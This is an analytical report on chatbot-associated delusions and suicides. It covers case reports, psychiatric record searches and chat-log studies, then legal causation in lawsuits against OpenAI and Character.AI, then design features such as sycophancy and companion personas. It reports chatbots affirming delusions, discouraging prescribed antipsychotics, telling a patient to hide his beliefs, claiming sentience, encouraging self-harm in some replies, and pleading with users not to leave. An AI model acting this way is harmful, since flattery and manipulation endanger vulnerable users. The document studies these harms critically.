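Journalists often call cases like Soelberg's "AI psychosis", which isn't an established diagnosis. Besides delusions, psychosis can involve hallucinations and disorganized thought, which are absent from many of the reported cases, so some researchers prefer the term "AI delusions". Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Sarma says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that "AI psychosis" implies that AI causes the illness directly.

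The label lumps together at least three situations. Someone who was well may become ill during heavy chatbot use. Someone who was already ill, or becoming ill, may get worse. And for some patients a chatbot is only the theme of the delusion, as radio and television were for earlier generations, so a person can have a delusion about ChatGPT without ever having used it. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires.

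*AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that the whole phenomenon is a familiar illness in a new form. But it concedes that chatbots increase the danger because they can agree with the patient. Soelberg's chatbot answered his questions about his mother, which a radio could not have done.

Psychiatrists also worry about confusing cause and effect. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode. Nobody thinks the showers cause the mania, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be an early symptom. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also note that an existing vulnerability may lead to intensive use. Sarma also suggests that a chatbot might worsen an episode, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had one anyway. That would still be a harm, but a smaller one than making a healthy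 person psychotic.

### Published case reports

Little clinical research has yet tested these possibilities. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. Much of the theory also relies on press reports. One widely used synthesis draws on 20 cases from the media.

The few detailed case reports are more useful, because psychiatrists examined the patient and read the chats. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California with no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him. She kept asking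 through another sleepless night, and it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy, a few hours before she was in a psychiatric hospital.

The chat log supports the view that ChatGPT helped form the delusion. But she had a mood disorder, took a prescription stimulant and had barely slept, and each of these can contribute to psychosis. Three months later she relapsed and believed again that she was in contact with her brother. She had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep on a flight. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the second delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse therefore weakens the case that the chatbot was necessary for the first episode.

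*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties in London with no psychiatric history. He became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine and then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. The psychiatrists think the drugs were the more likely cause.

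The chatbot may still have done harm by interfering with his treatment. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed in the emergency department, and he cited its advice when he refused it. But he refused the same antipsychotic again weeks later, while his care plan restricted chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time even without ChatGPT. His recovery doesn't show that the restriction helped, because he was also sleeping, taking medication for part of the time and staying off drugs.

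A Danish case report from August 2026 comes closest to showing a new illness in a healthy person. A student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. About a month later his family noticed that he was elated and unusually talkative. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT affirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. He spent five days in a psychiatric ward, never took the antipsychotic he had at first agreed to take, and was well and working seven months later.

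The patient's heavy chatbot use came before his visible illness, and no drugs were involved. The psychiatrists agree with him that the chatbot contributed to the illness. There are still reasons for caution. A close relative was dying, both his parents were seriously ill and he was finishing his thesis. Bipolar disorder also often first appears at his age, so another episode without a chatbot would make the chatbot a less likely cause. And he raised ChatGPT's role with a journalist only after reading an article about similar cases in America, although the chat log was recorded as events happened.

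### Searches of psychiatric records

Case reports can't show how many other patients have had similar experiences, so two research groups searched the notes of whole psychiatric services. Aarhus University's *New research* summarizes the Danish search, which covered the Central Denmark Region. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

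| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of notes | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in the service | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| What the search looked for | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings | AI-related keywords in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder |
| Patients with matching notes | 126 | 73, after the researchers removed irrelevant matches |
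| Possible harm from chatbot use | 38, including 11 with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders | 28, all with psychosis |
| Other patients | 32 with apparently constructive uses, such as company or learning about symptoms; 20 with practical uses | 17 with neutral uses; 28 with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use |

At Vanderbilt, some patients had a psychosis that a chatbot seemed to worsen. An equal number had delusions about AI but showed no sign of chatbot use. A press report that counted every patient with a delusion about AI as a victim of a chatbot would have doubled the number of victims.

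Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to play. It amplified existing symptoms in 18 and was the object of the delusion in six. It was a catalyst in only three, meaning that it set off new symptoms in people who had been healthy. One patient fitted no category. The raters agreed on about five cases in six before a colleague settled the disagreements, so a few different judgments could have doubled the catalyst group or emptied it.

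Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the other patients. Most of the 17 probably had a mental illness before the psychosis, so this is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 did, though the count may include drugs for the episode itself. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That would explain why they turn to a chatbot and why a bad answer does more damage then than later.

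None of the 28 fell into a fourth category, "coauthor", in which patient and chatbot develop a harmful story together. Yet Soelberg's chats look like this, and Augustin and colleagues consider such joint construction the main new feature of these delusions. Most likely, the category was empty because the raters had doctors' notes but no chat logs. A doctor might record that a patient talked to ChatGPT about being followed, but would seldom record which of them introduced each part of the story.

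Both searches also missed any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots or never wrote down the answer. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, and the staff didn't follow it up. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish search, believes it found only "the tip of the iceberg", but he also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff. Vanderbilt's finding that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 needs the same caution, because more than half of the study period fell after that date and chatbot use was growing throughout.

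Aarhus University opens its announcement by saying the study shows that patients risk getting worse, but later says the study doesn't document a direct causal link. Østergaard still thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure. These views are compatible, and a doctor can warn a patient with bipolar disorder without knowing whether healthy people are at risk.

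According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a Vanderbilt psychologist saw seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them may be among the 28, so adding the two figures could count them twice. A forensic psychiatrist in California reported that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated on violent felony charges. That proportion can't be applied to ordinary patients, let alone ordinary users.

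### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Chat logs can show what the medical notes leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers logs obtained from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. Many of the cases came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 labels for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message.

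By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. When they did, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another began by writing fiction with it and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

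The paper gives conflicting figures for some of its most quotable results. It puts sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. It reports that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, and elsewhere in 17%. The 17% may be a slip, because it is almost the same as the paper's rate for discouraging violence, 16.7%. The number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot is either 15 or all 19. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should also give the one that conflicts with it.

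Even a consistent sycophancy figure would need careful interpretation, because it includes summarizing what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. The language model's labels were also often wrong. Two of the researchers checked all 133 messages it had labeled as a user's violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They corrected those labels and the ones for suicidal thoughts by hand, but checked only a sample of the rest.

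The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion, so they can describe what happens in a delusional spiral but not how it differs from a long, harmless chat. They found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely to send and receive them.

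Newer chatbots haven't eliminated the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue the conversation histories of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, 12,591 turns in all, and the chatbots still showed the behaviors typical of a spiral. The test is hard because an earlier chatbot has often already gone along with the delusion, but the situation is realistic, since people do return to old conversations after a company has changed the model. The user's side of the history is fixed, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed the person's mind.

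Chat logs and medical records each leave out information that the other can supply. Moore and colleagues had chat logs but no official diagnoses for their 19 users, and the Vanderbilt raters had medical records but couldn't read what a chatbot had written. Sarma's group at UCSF is now inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, so that the researchers can compare them with the clinics' information about each patient's health. With dates from both, they might be able to tell whether a patient stopped sleeping before or after the all-night conversations started.

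## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a death

Almost none of these cases has both a complete chat log and complete medical records, with dates in each. Even with those records, an investigator would still have to decide what the chatbot had to do with the death, and the phrases in press reports don't help much. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) refers to a chatbot's "alleged role" in two deaths. KQED describes lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT "drove people to self-harm". Zane Shamblin's parents allege that it caused both his mental illness and his suicide, according to a law firm's summary, McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Evidence that proves one of these claims may not support the others.

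### Four claims that reports run together

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was present | Account data from the days before the death | Whether the chats mattered |
| It failed to help | Messages that showed danger, and inadequate replies to them | Whether a better reply would have changed anything |
| It raised the risk | Replies that encouraged the person, gave dangerous information or discouraged them from seeking help, with signs that they took it in | Whether they would have died anyway |
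| The death would not have happened without it | Evidence that nothing else would have led to the same death at that time | Who is to blame |

It is easy to prove that someone used a chatbot before they died, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so some of those who die by suicide will have used it recently, whatever it wrote to them.

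A chatbot's failure to help doesn't always raise the risk of suicide. If a man tells a chatbot he is suicidal and it changes the subject, he may be no worse off than if he had written in a diary. But he is worse off if he would otherwise have told someone who would have acted, so an investigator should look for anyone he might have told.

A lawsuit can allege both that a chatbot failed to help and that it raised the risk of suicide. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Mathias Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself, which would be a failure to help. The family also alleges that ChatGPT romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers, which, if true, could have raised the risk.

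Showing that a chatbot raised the risk of death doesn't settle whether the person would have lived without it. Speeding makes a crash more likely, but some drivers who crash while speeding would have crashed anyway. "Without it" can also mean either with no chatbot or with a safer one. A lonely teenager with no chatbot might have confided in a friend or in nobody, while a safer chatbot might have given the same teenager company and a better answer. Anyone who writes that a death would not have happened "without ChatGPT" should say which comparison they mean.

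Thongbue Wongbandue's death fits the fourth claim best, although he died after a fall and not by suicide. He was running for a train to meet a woman who existed only as a Meta chatbot, and it's hard to see why else he would have been making that trip. A chatbot's role is rarely so clear in a suicide, because the person might have reached the same decision without it.

### The argument for contribution

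The argument that a chatbot contributed to a suicide needs at least five steps:

1. The chatbot wrote things that could make a suicidal person more likely to act.
2. Its better replies didn't undo the effect.
3. The person got worse because of the chats, and not just during them.
4. Nothing else explains the death equally well.
5. The person would have been safer without the chatbot, or with a better one.

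Companies can respond to the first step by pointing out that the family's lawyers chose the excerpts. That objection is strongest when the quoted replies are about feelings or relationships, like ChatGPT's remark about Adam Raine's brother. It is much weaker if the chatbot gave practical information about a method, because that information is dangerous whatever came before it in the conversation.

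One objection to the second step is that many replies did urge the person to get help. Adam's case included such referrals, and *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that OpenAI's answer to his family cites ChatGPT's repeated refusals to respond to many of his questions about self-harm. This is the company's best evidence, and it shows that the replies did not all push him the same way. But good replies don't cancel out bad ones one for one. A referral does nothing once the user has ignored it, while dangerous information, or a reason not to tell one's mother, can stay with the user for weeks.

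The main objection to the third step is that the person was already ill. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years might have died without ever using a chatbot. But most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide, so the illness alone seldom explains why a person died in a particular week, and an ill person may also be easier to harm. An investigator needs to find out whether the illness changed course. If thoughts that had come and gone for years turned into a plan soon after the replies in question, that supports the family's case. If the plan came first, this step fails. The log can give the wrong impression of when the plan began, because people sometimes tell a chatbot about a plan they made long before.

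A death may also have other causes, such as a breakup, bullying, debt or alcohol. Calvert notes that many factors influence suicides, so courts will have to settle causation case by case. In similar suits against social media companies, the two sides are already arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence may well be relevant, but a second cause doesn't remove the first. A boy might have survived either the breakup or the chatbot alone. Another cause refutes the family's argument only if it would have been enough by itself to cause the death at that time.

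The fifth step is the hardest to defend, because the chatbot may have delayed the death. Someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to talk to may get through the night by talking to a chatbot, and the log could still look alarming. Such a delay would be valuable, since most people who survive a suicidal crisis don't later die by suicide. Still, a chatbot that helped someone once could harm them later. The objection is also much weaker when the comparison is with a safer chatbot, which could have provided the same company without the dangerous replies.

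Nobody disputes that Adam Raine was using ChatGPT before he died. If the figures in his parents' complaint are right, they are strong evidence that it failed to help him. The replies his parents quote make it plausible that ChatGPT raised his risk of suicide, but no public evidence shows whether he would have lived without those replies.

### The legal tests in plain words

Courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing, a test called but-for cause. In a product case, the wrongdoing is the defect, so a court compares what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had been better designed. It doesn't have to consider what would have happened without ChatGPT.

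California juries decide whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. This is usually not much easier to prove than but-for cause, because conduct doesn't normally count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is when two causes were each sufficient alone, such as two fires that meet and burn down a house.

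In 1997 California's supreme court relaxed the rule for asbestos cases, holding that cancer patients could win by proving that a company's asbestos had contributed substantially to their risk, without proving whose fibers started the tumor. Families could try the same argument against chatbot companies. If courts accepted it, families would only have to prove that a chatbot had contributed substantially to the risk of suicide. But by 1997 decades of research had shown that asbestos causes cancer, and there is no comparable research on chatbots and suicide.

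Companies are strictly liable for defective designs, which means a company can be liable even if it was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family proves that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

This gives lawyers a way to sue over a failure to help. The law rarely requires anyone to rescue a stranger, and in 1988 the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. A family can argue instead that a chatbot is badly designed if it detects danger and continues the conversation.

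The family also has to show that a better design would have made a difference, which is difficult with a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. An expert witness therefore can't point to the line of code behind a reply. Families may do better by criticizing the safeguards around the model. If they propose a rule that ends a conversation after repeated warnings, an expert can say exactly when it would have ended the conversation in the case.

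Failure to warn means a company didn't tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. Here too, the family must show that a warning would have changed what happened. Habib's father says his son "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known of a risk. He may be right, but a 15-year-old who felt well and used ChatGPT for schoolwork might have ignored a warning. A warning to his parents, who say they weren't worried about the product, might have been more likely to change what happened.

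Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions, for instance when the wrong left someone too ill to resist the impulse. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a reason to allege that a chatbot made its user ill, and that allegation deserves a particularly careful check against the medical records.

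Companies can also argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is harder to make about a user who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was suicidal.

### How a verdict differs from a scientific finding

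A civil jury decides whether a claim about what happened to one person is more likely than not to be true, based on whatever evidence the two sides present. Researchers usually ask whether chatbots change the number of suicides in a group, and they can answer that they don't know yet.

Chatbots can increase the number of suicides in a group even when no particular death was probably caused by one, judging by the statistics alone. In an invented example, 100 people in a large group would die by suicide in a year without chatbots, and 140 die with them. Assuming chatbots saved nobody, they caused 40 of the deaths. But if nothing distinguished one death from another, the chance that a chatbot made the difference in any particular death would be 40 in 140, or 29%. If families had to show a chance above 50%, all of them would lose their cases on the statistics alone. The number of deaths would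 have to more than double before the chance was that high.

A chat log can make one family's case much stronger or weaker than average. A jury could reasonably conclude from a single log that a chatbot caused a death, even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused. A verdict for the family and a study that found no overall increase in suicides could therefore both be correct.

### What a psychological autopsy could add

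A psychological autopsy is a structured attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind. Investigators interview relatives, friends, teachers and doctors, and read medical, school and police records. The method dates from the late 1950s, when the Los Angeles coroner asked psychologists to help decide whether some unexplained deaths were accidents or suicides. Researchers later used it to compare people who died by suicide with similar people who didn't.

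In a chatbot case, a psychological autopsy could cover what the chat log leaves out. A friend might remember the person repeating the chatbot's phrases, or might know that he stopped going out a month before the long chats began. Phone records might show whether he called a helpline. A doctor could say whether he had changed his medication. The log would also help the interviewers, because it is a dated record in the person's own words, which most psychological autopsies lack.

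Psychological autopsy has serious weaknesses. Relatives search for an explanation after a suicide, and their memories can shift to fit the one they find. A family that has sued also has a stake in the answer. Interviewers know that the person died by suicide, so ordinary teenage moods can look like warning signs. It would help if an investigator paid by neither side took each witness's account before showing them any of the chats. Even a very good psychological autopsy couldn't establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

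Researchers could learn more about risk from a large set of cases by comparing chatbot use among people who died by suicide with use among living people of the same age and diagnosis. They would have to search both groups' phones equally thoroughly. Otherwise the people who died might appear to have used chatbots more only because parents and police had gone through their phones.

The police inquiry into Habib's death may be the closest thing to a psychological autopsy in the cases described so far. But the one-sentence summary from his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law doesn't mention whom the police interviewed or whether they saw any medical records.

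### What the Garcia ruling left open

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that runs Character.AI and other defendants over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants asked for the suit to be dismissed, but in May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed much of it to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

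She did rule that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's strict liability claims, but only where those claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check would be a defect in the app. The message in which the character asked Setzer to come home might count as an expression within it, which may make that message the hardest part of the case to sue over.

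Conway also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the judge found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew about the product's harms. Such a finding does not mean the allegations were proved.

Character.AI argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what its characters write. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open, and later refused to certify it for an early appeal.

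Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output could decide many other cases. Calvert, who believes it does, argues that this protection would defeat most negligence claims unless the family could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. In the Florida State shooting litigation, a victim's widow contends that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

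After the January 2026 agreement to settle, Garcia's case would probably never resolve these questions. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost of a trial or the publication of its internal documents. A family may settle because it could lose or because it can't face years in court. Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represented the families, then issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety and teenagers. Neither the settlement nor this praise is good evidence of whether the app is safe or has caused a death.

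### The coordinated cases in California

A court may now rule on cause in the coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, or JCCP 5431). One judge can manage the evidence and legal questions that the suits share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what caused their own loss.

The court's February 2026 *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* found only that the cases were complex and suitable for coordination. It set no trial date. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and the bank suing over Suzanne Adams's death opposed it.

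Some of the plaintiffs are suing over injuries to themselves, although press reports have called these wrongful-death suits. Five of the eight cases in the original petition involve a death, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If a plaintiff suing over their own injuries won first, the verdict could show that a jury was willing to blame ChatGPT for a breakdown, but it would not settle whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicides.

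By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, by Focal News's count. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, and strict product liability doesn't cover services. National Law Review describes a split in the social media cases. In 2023 one California judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge assessed the platforms' features one at a time. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove the company was careless.

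OpenAI also faces a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause the suit because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve every claim, Daily Journal reports. His decision concerned which courts should hear the dispute. No jury has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths.

### The state suits against OpenAI

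Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, claiming that they knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and it uses Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Repeating the Raines' allegations in a state lawsuit doesn't add evidence for them.

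On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm range from suicide and delusions to poor tax advice.

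To win on the main charge, a state generally has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers. The state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, so a reporter shouldn't present a state victory as proof that it did.

At least two more states have sued OpenAI. Texas accuses the company of breaking consumer protection law with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon wants stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The $2 billion is a legal demand, not an estimate of the harm done.

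The state suits could still help the families by forcing OpenAI to hand over internal tests and warnings. Those documents might show what the company knew about its chatbot's replies to suicidal users.

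## Finding the design features that could cause harm

To argue that a chatbot's design is defective, someone has to name the part at fault. Calling the app addictive isn't enough, because a company needs to know which feature to change, such as a daily reward or stored memory. Most of the suspect features also do some good, so anyone judging them should also consider what users would lose without them.

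### Sycophancy

A chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone intending it. Developers usually train one in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers the developer chose. In the third stage, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until it scores well with that program. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the scoring program can learn to score agreement highly in general, and the chatbot then agrees with users who are mistaken.

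Contrary to this usual account, people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. In one, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 28% of the time and the less agreeable 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Mistaken claims about morality and relationships, which come up often with companions, were a worrying exception. On those claims, the more agreeable answer won by 23 percentage points in that collection but lost by two in another, which drew on annotators in five countries.

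*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of the second stage, which trains on example answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic on all three tests as they were after preference training. If the same is true of commercial models, developers can't blame most of the sycophancy on users' taste, because developers chose the example answers. But commercial models may be different. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites public accounts that blame lapses in released chatbots on too much weight given to short-term approval. The best-known lapse is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

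Sycophancy has a large effect on replies, whatever its origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier test in which 11 models backed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. A chatbot that does this would tell a girl that she was right about a fight with her mother, and tell the mother that she was right too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately with 34% of test messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Chatbots may therefore be least likely to contradict the people who most need it.

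However, agreement is often the right reply. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults in Australia who used role-play companions. One had quarreled with a friend, and the character replied that the user's view wasn't as wrong as the friend had said. Nobody could tell whether that was flattery or a fair correction without knowing what the quarrel was about.

### Memory and personalization

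A stored profile of the user can change a chatbot's reply to any question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by giving 14 models 3,298 invented messages designed to draw undeserved agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the imaginary user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. It raised the rate in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

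The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, as it often would in a companion app. The total rise was then between two and four points. So memory probably makes sycophancy somewhat worse, but how much depends heavily on the model.

Memory also has benefits. One person Deng and colleagues interviewed said a character who could go back through their history reconnected them with a time when they had been calmer. OpenAI's safety summaries are also a form of memory, since they carry warning signs from one chat to the next. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's tests, so they can be wrong. A chatbot without memory might flatter people less, but it couldn't connect a user's question with the despair they had expressed the night before.

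### Personas that claim feelings or a human life

People readily see a mind in a machine that produces fluent language. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot unrelated to the Chai persona of the same name in the Belgian case. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish this tendency from the design choices that encourage it, such as a name, a voice or emotional language. They add that people may respond to a chatbot as though it had a mind even when they know it is a program. If so, a disclaimer at the top of the screen will do little to prevent this.

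Rauh and colleagues counted design features that could cause harm in five companion apps. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script through each app, first creating an account, then exploring the free version, then paying for a subscription. Team members watched the recordings and marked each instance of manipulative design, human-like presentation, stereotyping or erotica, along with technical faults. For the second and third stages, two people annotated each app independently and then compared their annotations. The team made 575 annotations in all.

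| App | Unclear, missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Human-like presentation | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 171 | 55 |

The annotators also marked 89 manipulative features that didn't fit the first two columns. The table isn't a ranking of harm, because an app with more screens gives them more to mark, and a minor annoyance counts as much as a serious deception.

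More than a third of the human-like instances implied that the character had emotions, desires or some other inner life. About a quarter presented the character as acting in the physical world, for example by suggesting a walk or a coffee. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities. When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" HiWaifu's character sounded a little hurt but walked away. These were single replies, so another tester might get different ones.

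A warm manner may be what makes people willing to confide in a chatbot, but a chatbot can write kindly about the user's feelings without claiming any of its own. A character in a fantasy story needs feelings, but outside a story the user has chosen, it's hard to see what a user gains from believing that a program will miss them.

### Romantic and sexual role-play

During role-play, the persona's instructions to stay in character can conflict with a guardrail that requires the model to break character. A filter also can't always distinguish a dark story from a real intention to do harm.

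Deng and colleagues built a research platform with 500 characters based on popular ones from Character.AI and asked 102 adults to chat there every day for a week. Using OpenAI's moderation tool and their own checks, they flagged 2,912 of the 17,305 exchanges, or about one in six. Nearly all of these involved violence or harassment, including fantasy fights with game characters. Only 70 involved self-harm and 23 involved sex. The characters generally refused explicit sexual requests, but they rarely refused violence and tended to stay in character when the subject was self-harm. The participants knew that researchers were collecting their chats, so the low count for sex is weak evidence of what people do in private.

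Characters who acted as mentors or supportive friends reliably improved people's mood during a chat. With romantic characters, mood rose slightly among the healthiest participants and fell slightly among those with the most depression, loneliness and anxiety. Deng and colleagues call romantic personas particularly risky for vulnerable users. That may be right, but neither change in mood was statistically significant, so this study is weak evidence for it.

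It also matters whether the user chose the role-play. One interviewee complained that characters became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". In the walk-through by Rauh and colleagues, Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Romantic role-play may give pleasure or comfort to an adult who wants it, but that doesn't justify pushing it on an adult who doesn't, or offering sexual role-play to a minor at all.

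### Constant availability and manipulative goodbyes

A companion chatbot replies at any hour, for as long as the user wants to talk. Users value this, but it also means that a conversation can continue long after a friend would have gone to bed.

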